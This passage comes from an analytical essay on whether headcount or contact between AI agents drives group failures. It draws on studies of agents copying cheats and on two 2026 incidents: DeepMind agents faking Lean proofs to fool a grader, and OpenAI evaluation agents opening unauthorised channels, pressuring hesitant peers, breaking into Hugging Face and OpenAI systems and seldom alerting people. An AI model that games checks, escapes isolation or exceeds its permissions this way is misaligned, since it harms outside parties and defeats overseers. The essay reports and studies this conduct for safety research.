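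The study covers six models, but about 80% of the agents (16,129) ran on one of them, gpt-5.6-luna. These include all the agents in the two experiments most directly relevant to headcount and contact.

### Teams of seven and teams of 256

Experiment 13 comes closest to changing headcount alone. Agents worked on one problem in teams of 7 or 256, with 160 agents in each condition. Some agents saw an empty shared record, and others saw one showing six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. Those six were all of an agent's teammates in a team of 7, but only 6 of 255 in a team of 256. The larger team was almost 37 times the size of the smaller one, but its agents had the same amount to read.

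Vaid designed this experiment because some agents in the large networks of Experiment 14 had cheated before any of their neighbours did. They might have been encouraged by being on a large team, or by seeing honest teammates fail, which showed them that correct work goes unrewarded. If seeing those failures encouraged them, contact between agents would start the cheating even though there was no cheat to copy yet.

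Vaid highlights findings about the acceptance rule, the contents of the record and the behaviour of neighbours, but none about team size. This is weak evidence that size made little difference, because a summary can leave out a modest effect and the experiment could have missed one. With 160 agents per condition, if about a third cheated, as in the first round of the smaller teams, a difference in cheating rates of less than about 10 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

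Experiment 13 also tests a narrow form of headcount. Each condition had only 160 agents, so a team of 256 cannot have consisted entirely of live agents, and most of the larger team presumably existed only in the instructions. The comparison shows how an agent responds to the apparent size of its team. It does not test the most obvious effect of a large population, that more agents have a chance to invent a cheat.

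### One cheater among 256 agents

In Experiment 14, Vaid kept headcount at 256 and planted one cheater in each network. Some networks were clustered, with agents on a 16-by-16 grid with joined edges, where each agent had six neighbours. Others had random links. Honest agents stayed silent in some networks and posted warnings in others. Over four rounds, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

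Headcount cannot explain this gap, because both groups of agents belonged to networks of the same size. The number of neighbours cannot explain it in the clustered networks either, because every agent there had six. The agents differed in what their neighbours had done, so Experiment 14 is good evidence that cheating passes along links. It does not test whether agents with more links cheat more often. Testing that would require a second set of networks in which agents had, say, three neighbours or twelve.

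Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater but not which agents would cheat later, so some of the gap could reflect differences between rounds or between parts of a network. The experiments with planted records avoid this problem and also showed a large effect.

The 44% figure is enough for cheating to multiply. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026), a study of ideas that agents pass on, estimates as a rough rule that an idea tends to spread if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on at a meeting. At 44% that is about 2.3 others. The planted cheater has six neighbours, so it should convert about 2.6 of them. On the grid, however, the six neighbours of a newly converted agent include the planted cheater and two agents that have already seen the cheat because they are also the planted cheater's neighbours. That leaves three new ones and an average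 of 1.3 further converts.

Even when headcount and the number of neighbours stay the same, the shape of a network can also change how far a cheat spreads. If one planted cheat moves one step per round, it can reach at most 6 agents on the grid by the end of the first round, 18 by the second, 36 by the third and 60 by the fourth, which is less than a quarter of the network. With six random links per agent, it can reach at most 6 agents by the end of the first round, 36 by the second and 186 by the third, and it could reach everyone by the fourth. These figures are upper limits, not measured results.

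Vaid ran too few networks to compare the effects of their shapes reliably. The experiment involved 2,292 agents, almost exactly the number in nine networks of 255 live agents each. Two shapes, with and without warnings, make up to four arrangements, so each arrangement had perhaps two or three networks, and each network counts as a single observation.

Headcount does affect how often cheating begins, as the contagion models predicted. If 2% of agents cheat without a cheating neighbour, about five agents in a network of this size will do so in the first round, roughly twice as many as the planted cheater should cause to cheat.

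### Exposure to an example and frequency of interaction

An agent's interaction density, or how often it deals with others, is different from its exposure, or what it sees. An agent can have many interactions without encountering a cheat, or it can find one in a single file and may then change its behaviour. Most of Vaid's experiments vary exposure rather than interaction density.

Repeated exposure to cheating adds little when one example is nearly enough to convert an agent. If the first accepted cheat converts 94% of the agents that see it, seeing the same teammate cheat every round after that can add at most six percentage points. If each example instead had an independent 5% chance of converting an agent, ten examples would convert about 40% of agents, and an agent's number of contacts with cheaters would predict its behaviour well.

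Even so, having more partners makes the first exposure more likely. In Vaid's teams of 4 and 16, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. If those cheats were independent, an agent in the second round would have a 70% chance of finding at least one among three teammates' submissions, and a 99.8% chance among fifteen. The larger team could therefore show more cheating even if seeing a cheat affected agents equally in both teams. An observer could attribute the increase to headcount or to interaction density, depending on whether they recorded team size or number of partners.

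In this example, team size and number of partners both affect cheating by changing agents' exposure to it. An experimenter could test this by varying the number of partners, recording whether each agent had opened a file containing a cheat, and checking whether the number of partners still predicted cheating among agents with the same exposure. Crowding researchers rarely had evidence for every step in such a chain. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, likewise separate contact from adoption after exposure, and list contact rates among the quantities that researchers still have to measure in groups of agents as they run.

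Seeing another agent cheat can also affect an agent after the contact ends. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record, either in the same conversation or through a fresh agent that received the first one's notes. On this problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Both groups had the same contact with others at that point, so current interaction density would not explain the difference. Similarly, the low density of Universe 25 in its last years would not have explained why the surviving mice did not breed.

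Information about other agents can affect an agent that never interacts with them. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave purchasing agents an environmental rule and, in some conditions, a description of what had happened to another agent, such as escaping an audit. Information about peers' outcomes was one of several pressures that produced large failures to follow the rule across the twelve models they tested.

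Contact can also reduce cheating, depending on its content and timing. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced cheating if it arrived before the system had accepted the cheat, but later warnings largely failed. A one-line notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater also reduced copying. Warnings and audit notices give agents more to read, so a simple count of interactions would rise while cheating fell.

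### More examples from one cheating agent

A better test varies the amount of contact while keeping the number of agents and the number of partners fixed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used small open models that had learned to cheat during training. One such agent gave a second agent 3, 5 or 10 of its past submissions, all of which had passed a flawed automatic check. The second agent then wrote code for a different task. That code counted as cheating only if it contained a known cheating method, passed the flawed check and failed a stricter one.

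| Model that saw the submissions | Cheated after 3 | Cheated after 5 | Cheated after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

More examples clearly increased cheating by Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B. This supports the hypothesis in a limited form, because the pair of agents stayed the same and only the amount that passed between them grew. But tripling the number of examples barely affected Claude Opus 5 and had no visible effect on GPT-5.5. The choice of model mattered far more, as the share that cheated after ten examples ranged from 0.4% to 84.9% across the five models.

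The source of the examples also mattered. The table shows results for a source based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. A second source, based on Gemma-3-12B, favoured a different method of cheating, which Claude Opus 4.7 copied less than 19% of the time however many submissions it saw. Ten examples of the second method therefore had less effect than three of the first. Hu and colleagues suggest that the first method resembled ordinary, reusable code, while the second looked irrelevant to the task.

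GPT-5.5's resistance also depended on the situation. When its first attempt failed, it received the error report and could revise its code with the examples still available. It cheated in 14.5% of these cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten, although the rates varied considerably between runs. In Vaid's experiments, every honest solution failed a visible test, which may be one reason a single accepted cheat had such a strong effect there.

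To work out when a cheat spreads through a larger population, Hu and colleagues calculate a propagation factor:

R = kθ/u

Let k be the number of earlier submissions that each agent reads, θ the chance that it adopts a cheat when exactly one of them contains it, and u the chance that it produces a passing solution when it sees no cheats. If a small share x of the submissions in circulation are cheats, an agent has a chance of about kx of reading one and about kθx of producing another. Dividing kθx by u gives the approximate share of cheats among the next set of passing submissions. This share is x multiplied by R = kθ/u, so cheating spreads when R is above 1 and declines when R is below 1.

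Suppose that each agent reads five submissions and, when one of them is a cheat, adopts it 10% of the time. If agents can solve 80% of tasks by themselves, R is about 0.6 and the cheat fades because genuine solutions displace it. If they can solve only 25%, R is 2 and the share of cheats doubles at first. Headcount, the number of submissions read and the agents' willingness to cheat are the same in both cases.

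The formula seems to support the contact hypothesis, because it contains no headcount and k is close to a measure of interaction density. But θ may depend on k. A cheat could be less persuasive as one of ten examples than as one of five, because the agent sees more honest work beside it. If doubling k halves θ, R stays the same, so more reading would not change the spread. The same happens when agents divide a fixed amount of attention among more partners.

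Hu and colleagues also saw cheats pass along chains of agents after the original source had left. On the full set of tasks, genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats. On tasks the agents found hard, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. Comments defending the cheat appeared in the copied code and became more common and more persuasive along the chain. An interaction late in such a chain could do more harm than an early one, even though each agent read the same number of submissions.

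By contrast, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas spread less well in a team of six when they had to pass through one intermediary to reach the rest of the team. However, the researchers had refined those ideas in teams where the first agent could contact everyone directly, so they had selected ideas for how well they persuaded a first listener, without testing whether they still worked when that listener repeated them.

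Cheating can also change who interacts with whom. In another experiment, an orchestrator assigned each task to one of four coders. Several models acting as orchestrator chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same agent, because they could see its high pass rate. If agents share their submissions, the others then see more cheating. Frequent contact with a cheater could therefore result from the cheater's success as well as cause further cheating.

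Contact with honest agents had the opposite effect when their work succeeded. In a test by Hu and colleagues, an agent combined submissions from one cheating coder and three honest ones. The final code almost never contained a cheat when at least one honest submission passed the automatic check, but cheats survived more often when none passed. Reading more of one another's work could therefore reduce cheating in a group of capable agents.

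### One library for a hundred agents

In these experiments, researchers decided what each agent would see. Six researchers at Google DeepMind, who had set out to study collaboration rather than cheating, gave their agents more freedom. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes their case study, published in September 2026. One hundred agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in the proof-checking language Lean. They had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added the file to the library for all the agents to study.

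The instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit. In just under an hour, the agents legitimately solved 37 problems. Then one of them discovered a flaw in the grader. Others found its false proofs in the library, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

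A library puts every agent in contact with every other because nobody has to choose a recipient. An agent would have to send 99 private messages to tell the whole group about a method, but all 99 others could read a single accepted proof in the library. Even an agent that never wrote to anyone could be influenced by all 99. Each agent's number of possible partners was the headcount minus one, so this study cannot separate the effects of interaction density from those of headcount. The message board that OpenAI's agents used without authorisation created similar all-to-all contact.

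However, far fewer agents encountered the cheating than could have. According to The Next Web, 62% of the agents never noticed it and kept working on hard proofs until no problems were left. About 9% dismissed the rules and cheated, another 5% cheated after first refusing, and the remaining 24% objected. All the agents had access to the same library, so the number of possible partners does not predict which ones would cheat.

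How much an agent read probably mattered most at the beginning, when false proofs were rare. Each problem closed after the first accepted proof, so the library held at most one proof per problem. When it contained 37 genuine proofs and one false one, an agent that opened five at random had a 13% chance of finding the false one. By the end, 34 of the 71 proofs were false, and an agent opening five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one. The agent still had to recognise a false proof before it could copy the method or object to it.

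Of the roughly 38 agents that noticed, more objected than cheated. The share that cheated was far below the 94% in Vaid's teams, even though the library contained many accepted cheats. The figures are not directly comparable, because the model, task and instructions differed, and the DeepMind agents still had a chance of solving some of their problems honestly. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat 94% as a general rate at which agents pick up cheating.

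The converts give some indication of what changed their behaviour. One had seen others cheat without consequence and concluded that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff". It was responding to accepted examples, as in Vaid's experiments. Another watched the supply of problems shrink and decided to cheat faster, because it was competing for a limited resource. There were a hundred agents and 71 problems, and each problem closed permanently once someone had a proof accepted, so every successful cheat left fewer for the rest. Reading fewer proofs would not have relieved that pressure, but leaving each problem open to everyone might have.

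The DeepMind researchers argue that the channels that spread the cheat also allowed agents to resist it, and that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. The first claim is well supported. One agent inspected the library, found the false proofs and told three others. Another confirmed the flaw, refused to use it and posted a public warning. Others organised a boycott or asked the organisers to revoke the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

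The second half is only partly convincing. The first cheater found the flaw without copying anyone, so isolation would not have stopped that agent. But other agents learned the method from the library. Ten separate libraries for ten agents each would have kept headcount at 100 while limiting a false proof's direct reach to nine other agents. If the cheating had then stayed in one or two groups, that would be much stronger evidence for interaction density than a single swarm with one library can provide. Each group would also have had fewer agents able to notice a false proof, so the experimenter would need to measure how quickly objections appeared as well as how far the cheat spread.

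The objectors had no way to enforce their complaints. They sent them to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run, and the false proofs stayed in the library with the system's approval. Vaid's results suggest why warnings were not enough. Warnings largely failed once the system had accepted a cheat, but telling agents that an acceptance had been reversed still reduced copying. Letting honest agents have an acceptance reviewed and reversed might therefore have slowed the spread without removing agents or closing channels.

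## Moltbook and OpenAI's evaluation agents

Researchers chose which communication channels agents had in the experiments on cheating, but nobody had that kind of control over two much larger populations of agents in 2026. Tens of thousands of agents could meet on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but most of them barely interacted. OpenAI meant the agents in a cybersecurity test to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 of those then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

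### Many agents and little contact on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in early 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. An agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook about every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps adding a comment or a post.

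The number of agents depends on the period and the counting method. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) counted 90,704 active agents between 28 January and 20 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found about 120,000 by 9 March, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) lists 175,036.

Yee and Koh sorted the agents by their position in the network of replies and mentions. They placed 93.5% in a low-activity group on the margin and identified 77 agents as the main hubs. The 2.73 million recorded interactions average about 30 per agent over 24 days, or 1.3 a day, but activity was so uneven that the typical agent had far fewer. In the *Agents in the Wild* (2026) data, the median agent had not replied to anyone.

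Most contact between agents went one way. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1.15 million links from one agent to another, about 9.5 per agent on average, and only 3.3% were returned, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Nearly 60% of posts received no comment. In 85.6% of the threads that had comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. Posts that only carry out transactions in digital tokens may account for part of this lack of interaction. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports deeper threads and more mutual replies after excluding them.

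Joint work was rare. Yee and Koh searched 60,045 technical threads for those in which at least three agents exchanged at least five comments over half an hour or more. They found 164, of which 11 (6.7%) reached their threshold for success. On average, the joint threads scored 0.88 standard deviations below threads of similar length by a single agent. Yee and Koh acknowledge that the joint threads may have dealt with harder problems. Their score also gives credit for code, tests, valid syntax and the length and tone of comments, but does not measure whether anyone solved the problem.

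Successful threads had an average of 21.0 participants and unsuccessful ones 9.4, the opposite of what we would expect if crowding had spoiled these efforts. How densely the participants were linked made no significant difference. The higher average is only weak evidence that more agents help, because there were just 11 successes, and a thread with more participants is more likely to include one who posts some code.

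### Withdrawal or instructions

Crowding can reduce contact, as when some of Calhoun's animals withdrew. On Moltbook, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped acting at least two days before the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day record. This might look like the same kind of withdrawal.

The checklist is a better explanation. Around 11 February, new posts rose to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000, so at least 14 posts in 15 can't have received a comment that day. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace this shift to a change in the platform's instruction files. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts fell by half. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a step on the list. The agents also kept no lasting memory between sessions, so earlier encounters are unlikely to have worn them down.

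Moltbook's failures therefore look more like the result of too little useful contact than of too much. Harmful posts, including leaked passwords and instructions for attacks, stayed up partly because agents hardly ever judged one another's contributions. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. But most of the inactivity was not a collective breakdown, because the agents had no shared task to fail at.

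People also steered much of what happened. The platform's staff wrote the checklist, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that anyone with the right access key could post in an agent's name. Several of the screenshots that made Moltbook famous came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a study that used the timing of activity to tell people from agents and found that people had started many of the viral episodes. An early assessment called the authorship of posts "fundamentally ambiguous", so any estimate of how many posts people steered would be doubtful. Moltbook shows that a very large headcount can exist with little interaction, but it is a poor guide to how agents behave without human direction.

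### How OpenAI's isolated agents met

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

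OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. Two members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research. The timeline below combines both accounts with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which describes the alert of 27 June.

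| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board, and they let the evaluation continue |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the internal service that hosts the board; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI begins restarting the tests, with tens of thousands of agents |
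| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds more join in |
| 12 July | Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |
| 19 July | After agents have also taken control of some of OpenAI's own computers, an alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

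The outage of 4 July resembles the overloaded queues described earlier, so either headcount or the rate of requests could have been responsible.

The main July board began when an agent decided that its task was impossible and used an unintended channel to ask others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part. That is at most 6% of the "tens of thousands" launched, if the phrase means at least 20,000. These agents had much more contact with each other than Moltbook's did, though there were far fewer of them.

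| | Moltbook | OpenAI agents' board |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90,704 | about 1,200 |
| Period | 24 days | about 5 days |
| Interactions or messages | 2.73 million | about 63,000, not counting files |
| Per agent per day (calculated) | 1.3 | 10 |

The two counts do not measure exactly the same thing. Many of OpenAI's agents also ran for only part of the five days, so their rate while running was higher than ten. OpenAI's agents wrote to one another more directly too, with about 39% of the messages naming a particular recipient.

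### Taking up one another's aims

The agents on the board were trying to pass tasks they could not solve. Within hours they had found a way to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained the text, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

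*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the episode with how people communicate in disasters, and uses this false belief to show how contact can affect a group's judgement. Agents confirmed the claim to one another, but all the confirmations went back to the same document, so agreement grew without new evidence. Contact probably spread the error to agents that had not read the document, though a lone agent that had read it could have made the same mistake.

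Agents also gave up their own goals to serve those of other agents. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. Others pressured their peers. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought an action against Hugging Face would do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead.

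Crowding did cause problems on parts of the board. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. When the main list of messages became unwieldy, one agent set up a separate inbox where others could write to it, and the practice spread. The inboxes divided a large population into smaller spaces, as the suites did in the Stony Brook dormitories, but the agents created the inboxes on their own initiative.

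### Evidence for contact as the cause

The timing of the attack is better explained by contact between agents than by their number. METR estimates that about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems and posted it. Participation then rose above 90% within hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than nine in ten joined. OpenAI had also been launching new batches of agents, but the growth in headcount doesn't explain why agents already running changed course soon after reading the same message.

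Some agents gave their peers as a reason to continue. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits the experiments in which agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat. But the agent mentioned the impossible task first, and peers were not the most common motive. METR had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed. The reasons included interest in the scorer for 97 agents, interest in solutions or other agents' records for 89, a direct assignment for 25, and helping peers or the group for 21.

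These labels may understate the effect of contact, because an agent that joined to learn about the scorer had often heard from other agents that Hugging Face was worth searching. The labels are also uncertain, because the investigators did not have time to check them carefully and warn that the model doing the analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about.

Contact also made the attack feasible. Agents shared discoveries that others used immediately, and METR judges that the group reached several milestones that similar agents working alone probably would not have, even with much more time. An agent with the same intentions but no board might have tried something comparable and failed.

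### Selection and impossible tasks

The agents on the board were not a random sample. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Its peers' example may then have given it a justification for something it was inclined to do anyway. Anderson suggests this could also explain why no agent is known to have reported the others. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person.

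Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. Others objected to particular tactics, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But METR found that such hesitation rarely changed what agents did. The group may have persuaded them, or they may have already been inclined to take part.

The agents' tasks were also alike. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on the same kind of problem might have made similar choices without any contact, especially since about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. Factors other than headcount and contact can also have a large effect. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

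The most useful comparison would be with agents that had equally hopeless tasks but never found the board. There must have been many. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over 20,000 agents, about 4,400 received one of the 198 hopeless ones, well over three times the number on the board. But the investigators found their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion, so the transcripts do not show how often other agents tried to break into outside systems. A fair comparison would also have to match agents by model and computing budget, because those with the largest budgets produced most of the activity.

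The contrast with Moltbook cannot fill this gap. OpenAI's agents had more contact with each other, but they also shared a pressing problem, which Simon proposes as the reason they organised themselves and Moltbook's agents did not. The two groups also ran on different models under different instructions. The erasure of the board does not provide a test either, because OpenAI paused a number of evaluations while it rebuilt the service. Activity against Hugging Face dropped when many agents stopped on 12 July, but the group lost members, messages and coordinators at the same time.

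### More agents, more chances of a channel

According to METR, the group's projects were possible partly because tens of thousands of agents were launched at the same time, some with budgets for many days. Headcount may matter here because it makes contact between agents more likely.

A channel needs one agent to open it and others to find it. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening one, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − 0.9999^N. If 4% of agents search where they would notice the channel, then 1,200 out of 30,000 would notice it, which is the number METR counted. Both rates are invented for illustration.

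| Agents sharing one system | Chance that at least one opens a channel | Agents expected to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1,200 |

No agent in this example becomes more inclined to cheat or communicate as the group grows. The larger group still has far more contact, because an act that is rare for any one agent becomes almost certain to happen somewhere in the group, and those who discover it have more potential partners. The real boards fit this pattern. Agents had used one in June, and after OpenAI erased it, they set up two more on 8 July, about five hours apart. The agent that opened the second did not know about the first.

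This complicates the choice between interaction density and headcount as explanations. Once a board exists, the number of partners an agent has may well predict its behaviour better than the number of agents launched. Before then, an operator who has forbidden all contact would record an interaction density of zero, so the operator might have only the headcount as a warning.

The relevant headcount is the number of agents that share a system, which may be much smaller than the total. If the operator divided the same 30,000 agents among 300 separate systems of 100, about three systems would develop a channel, and about four agents would find each channel. Roughly 12 agents would then be in contact instead of 1,200.

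Separate systems would help less if the agents could reach the public internet. Simon describes another group of OpenAI's agents, which had permission to read the web but not to write to it. Starting in May, they made about 17,000 edits to a dormant programming wiki under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating through public code repositories across separate test runs. If agents can write to public sites, the group sharing a system may include every agent that can reach the same page.

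## Does the crowding analogy hold without a shared physical space?

Two agents that write to the same public page may run on different continents, and neither takes up room the other needs, so physical density has no direct meaning for them. The comparison with crowded animals could still hold, because researchers explained much of the harm crowding does to people by overload, loss of control and interference, none of which strictly requires a shortage of floor space. Stress, territory and the rearing of young are harder to translate into software.

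### Overload

An agent's context is the text that its model reads before each step, including instructions, tool results and messages from other agents. In a group chat, contact with other agents adds text directly to each agent's context. *MarkovSim* (2026), a paper on agents that run engineering simulations, describes systems in which a manager broadcasts every message to every agent, so each agent reads all the messages even though the work is divided among them. In one system, the model lost track of its constraints as failed attempts accumulated in the context, well before the context reached its limit.

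Suppose each agent writes 400 tokens per round. In a group chat of five, each agent has 1,600 tokens from the others to read per round, and in a group chat of fifty it has 19,600. If each agent receives messages from only four others, it has 1,600 tokens to read per round regardless of headcount.

The harm from extra text depends on what the text contains. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked small models to recall a code from a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the statement, one model still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Liu then filled the same space with similar statements, some of which gave other codes for the river, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

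The explanation lies in how a model divides its attention. Each token receives a weight, and the share that goes to the correct statement is

share = w / (w + the weights of all other tokens)

where w is the correct statement's own weight. If a thousand irrelevant tokens each have a ten-thousandth of that weight, the statement keeps 91% of the attention. Two rival statements with the same weight as the correct one would leave it only a third. In Liu's tests, the attention left on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in performance, while length explained at most 8%.

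If this carries over to messages, two partners that contradict each other could overload an agent more than twenty that send irrelevant reports. Interaction density would then predict failure only to the extent that having more partners means more contradictions. Liu's main results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters that had to retrieve a single fact, so larger models may be less affected.

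Length could still matter in other tasks. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced distracting text with blank space, and two models still did worse as the input grew. But blank space may be harmful in its own way. On a general-knowledge test, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of it cut one small model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four larger, flagship models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their contexts were full, even on fairly easy questions. This resembles the withdrawal of crowded animals, but the models were searching for information rather than dealing with a crowd.

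*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) presents evidence that context length is not the cause. Nine models, mostly older ones, worked through tasks in which each step depended on the last. Shortening the context made success fall faster as the number of steps grew, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline. If so, contact harms agents mainly by adding steps, and the debating teams did take twice as many turns as teams without contact. However, shortening the context removed some of the agent's own earlier work, and removing other agents' messages might have a different effect.

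### Control over contact

A student in a crowded dormitory could avoid others by closing the door, but an agent's ability to avoid contact depends on the software around it. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation in which agents live on a grid, a message reaches every agent within a set distance, and those agents cannot opt out of receiving it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulates towns where the software blocks some social actions unless the other agent consents.

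More often, the designer decides which messages an agent sees. The framework in *POIROT* (2026) shows each agent only the exchanges it took part in. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) describes a moderator that limits incoming messages to protect each agent's attention. These filters could prevent overload, but they don't give the agent any more control over its contacts.

An agent can also read a message and disregard it, but this is a weaker defence than refusing it because the text stays in the context. If Liu's results apply, a contradictory message can still draw attention away from the correct one.

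Apparently no one has published a test of whether control matters to agents by itself. An experimenter could let one group of agents choose which messages to open, and give each agent in a second group exactly the messages that a partner in the first group chose, so that both groups read the same content. If both groups failed equally often, control would matter only because it changes what agents read.

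### Interference

Interference carries over to agents more easily, because they can get in one another's way through any file or server they share. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents twenty programming subtasks. The median number of failed tests was 4 when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance and 19 when the agents chose their own. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote finished work and started on pieces whose prerequisites did not exist yet.

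Team sizes were the same under both arrangements, so headcount cannot explain the gap. The self-organised teams also sent more messages, but many of their failures came directly from clashes over files. The harm depends on what the interaction interrupts, as it did for the young mice in Universe 25.

### Stress, territory and young

Bodily stress has no obvious counterpart in an AI agent. A crowded chimpanzee may behave peacefully while its cortisol stays high, and it carries that stress from one encounter to the next. An agent's cluttered context also carries forward the effects of earlier encounters, but this is another case of overload rather than a separate mechanism.

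Agents sometimes claim territory. In *TerraLingua*, where agents could leave texts on the grid for others to read, one wrote, "This area is under my control," and threatened trespassers. In the game-building swarms, agents that kept to their own files had fewer conflicts. But a growing population need not cause a shortage of territory, since an operator can give each new agent its own workspace.

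Failed rearing has the weakest counterpart among AI agents. An agent in *TerraLingua* can spend energy to create another, which inherits a slightly altered personality and has the model's full abilities from its first step. The new agent needs no nursing and does not have to learn to court. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a similar simulation with reproduction and plentiful resources, in which the population grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths.

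One *TerraLingua* condition superficially resembles the last years of Universe 25. Agents whose instructions encouraged creativity wrote many texts but neglected food and reproduction. Their populations lasted an average of 108 steps, compared with 1,671 under the standard instructions. The instructions, not crowding, caused this failure. If Calhoun was right that the mice died out because they grew up without normal social bonds, agents that start fully formed face no comparable threat.

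### Copies, resets and separate workspaces

The last mice in Universe 25 did not resume breeding after the population fell. AI agents, however, can be "forked or repurposed at will," as Anthropic puts it. An operator can stop every agent at once, start fresh copies and put each on its own machine, so damage from contact can end with the session.

Agents' influence on one another lasts longer if memory or shared files carry it forward. Some of Vaid's agents passed notes to fresh agents, and cheating continued on the next problem. If an operator restarts a group but keeps its notes, code and message board, the new agents can still pick up what the old ones learned from one another.

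Wiping everything also destroys the agents' useful work. Compaction, in which the agent replaces its history with a summary, is a partial remedy. In an example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a scheduled summary erased four facts the agent had already verified, so the agent had to guess.

Contact also takes more resources, relative to action, for agents than for people. Human organisations may spend a long time in meetings before they act. Anthropic points out that passing on context takes an agent about as many resources as acting on it. A team of agents could therefore use up much of its capacity on contact that a human team would consider minor.

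### Identical agents that never meet

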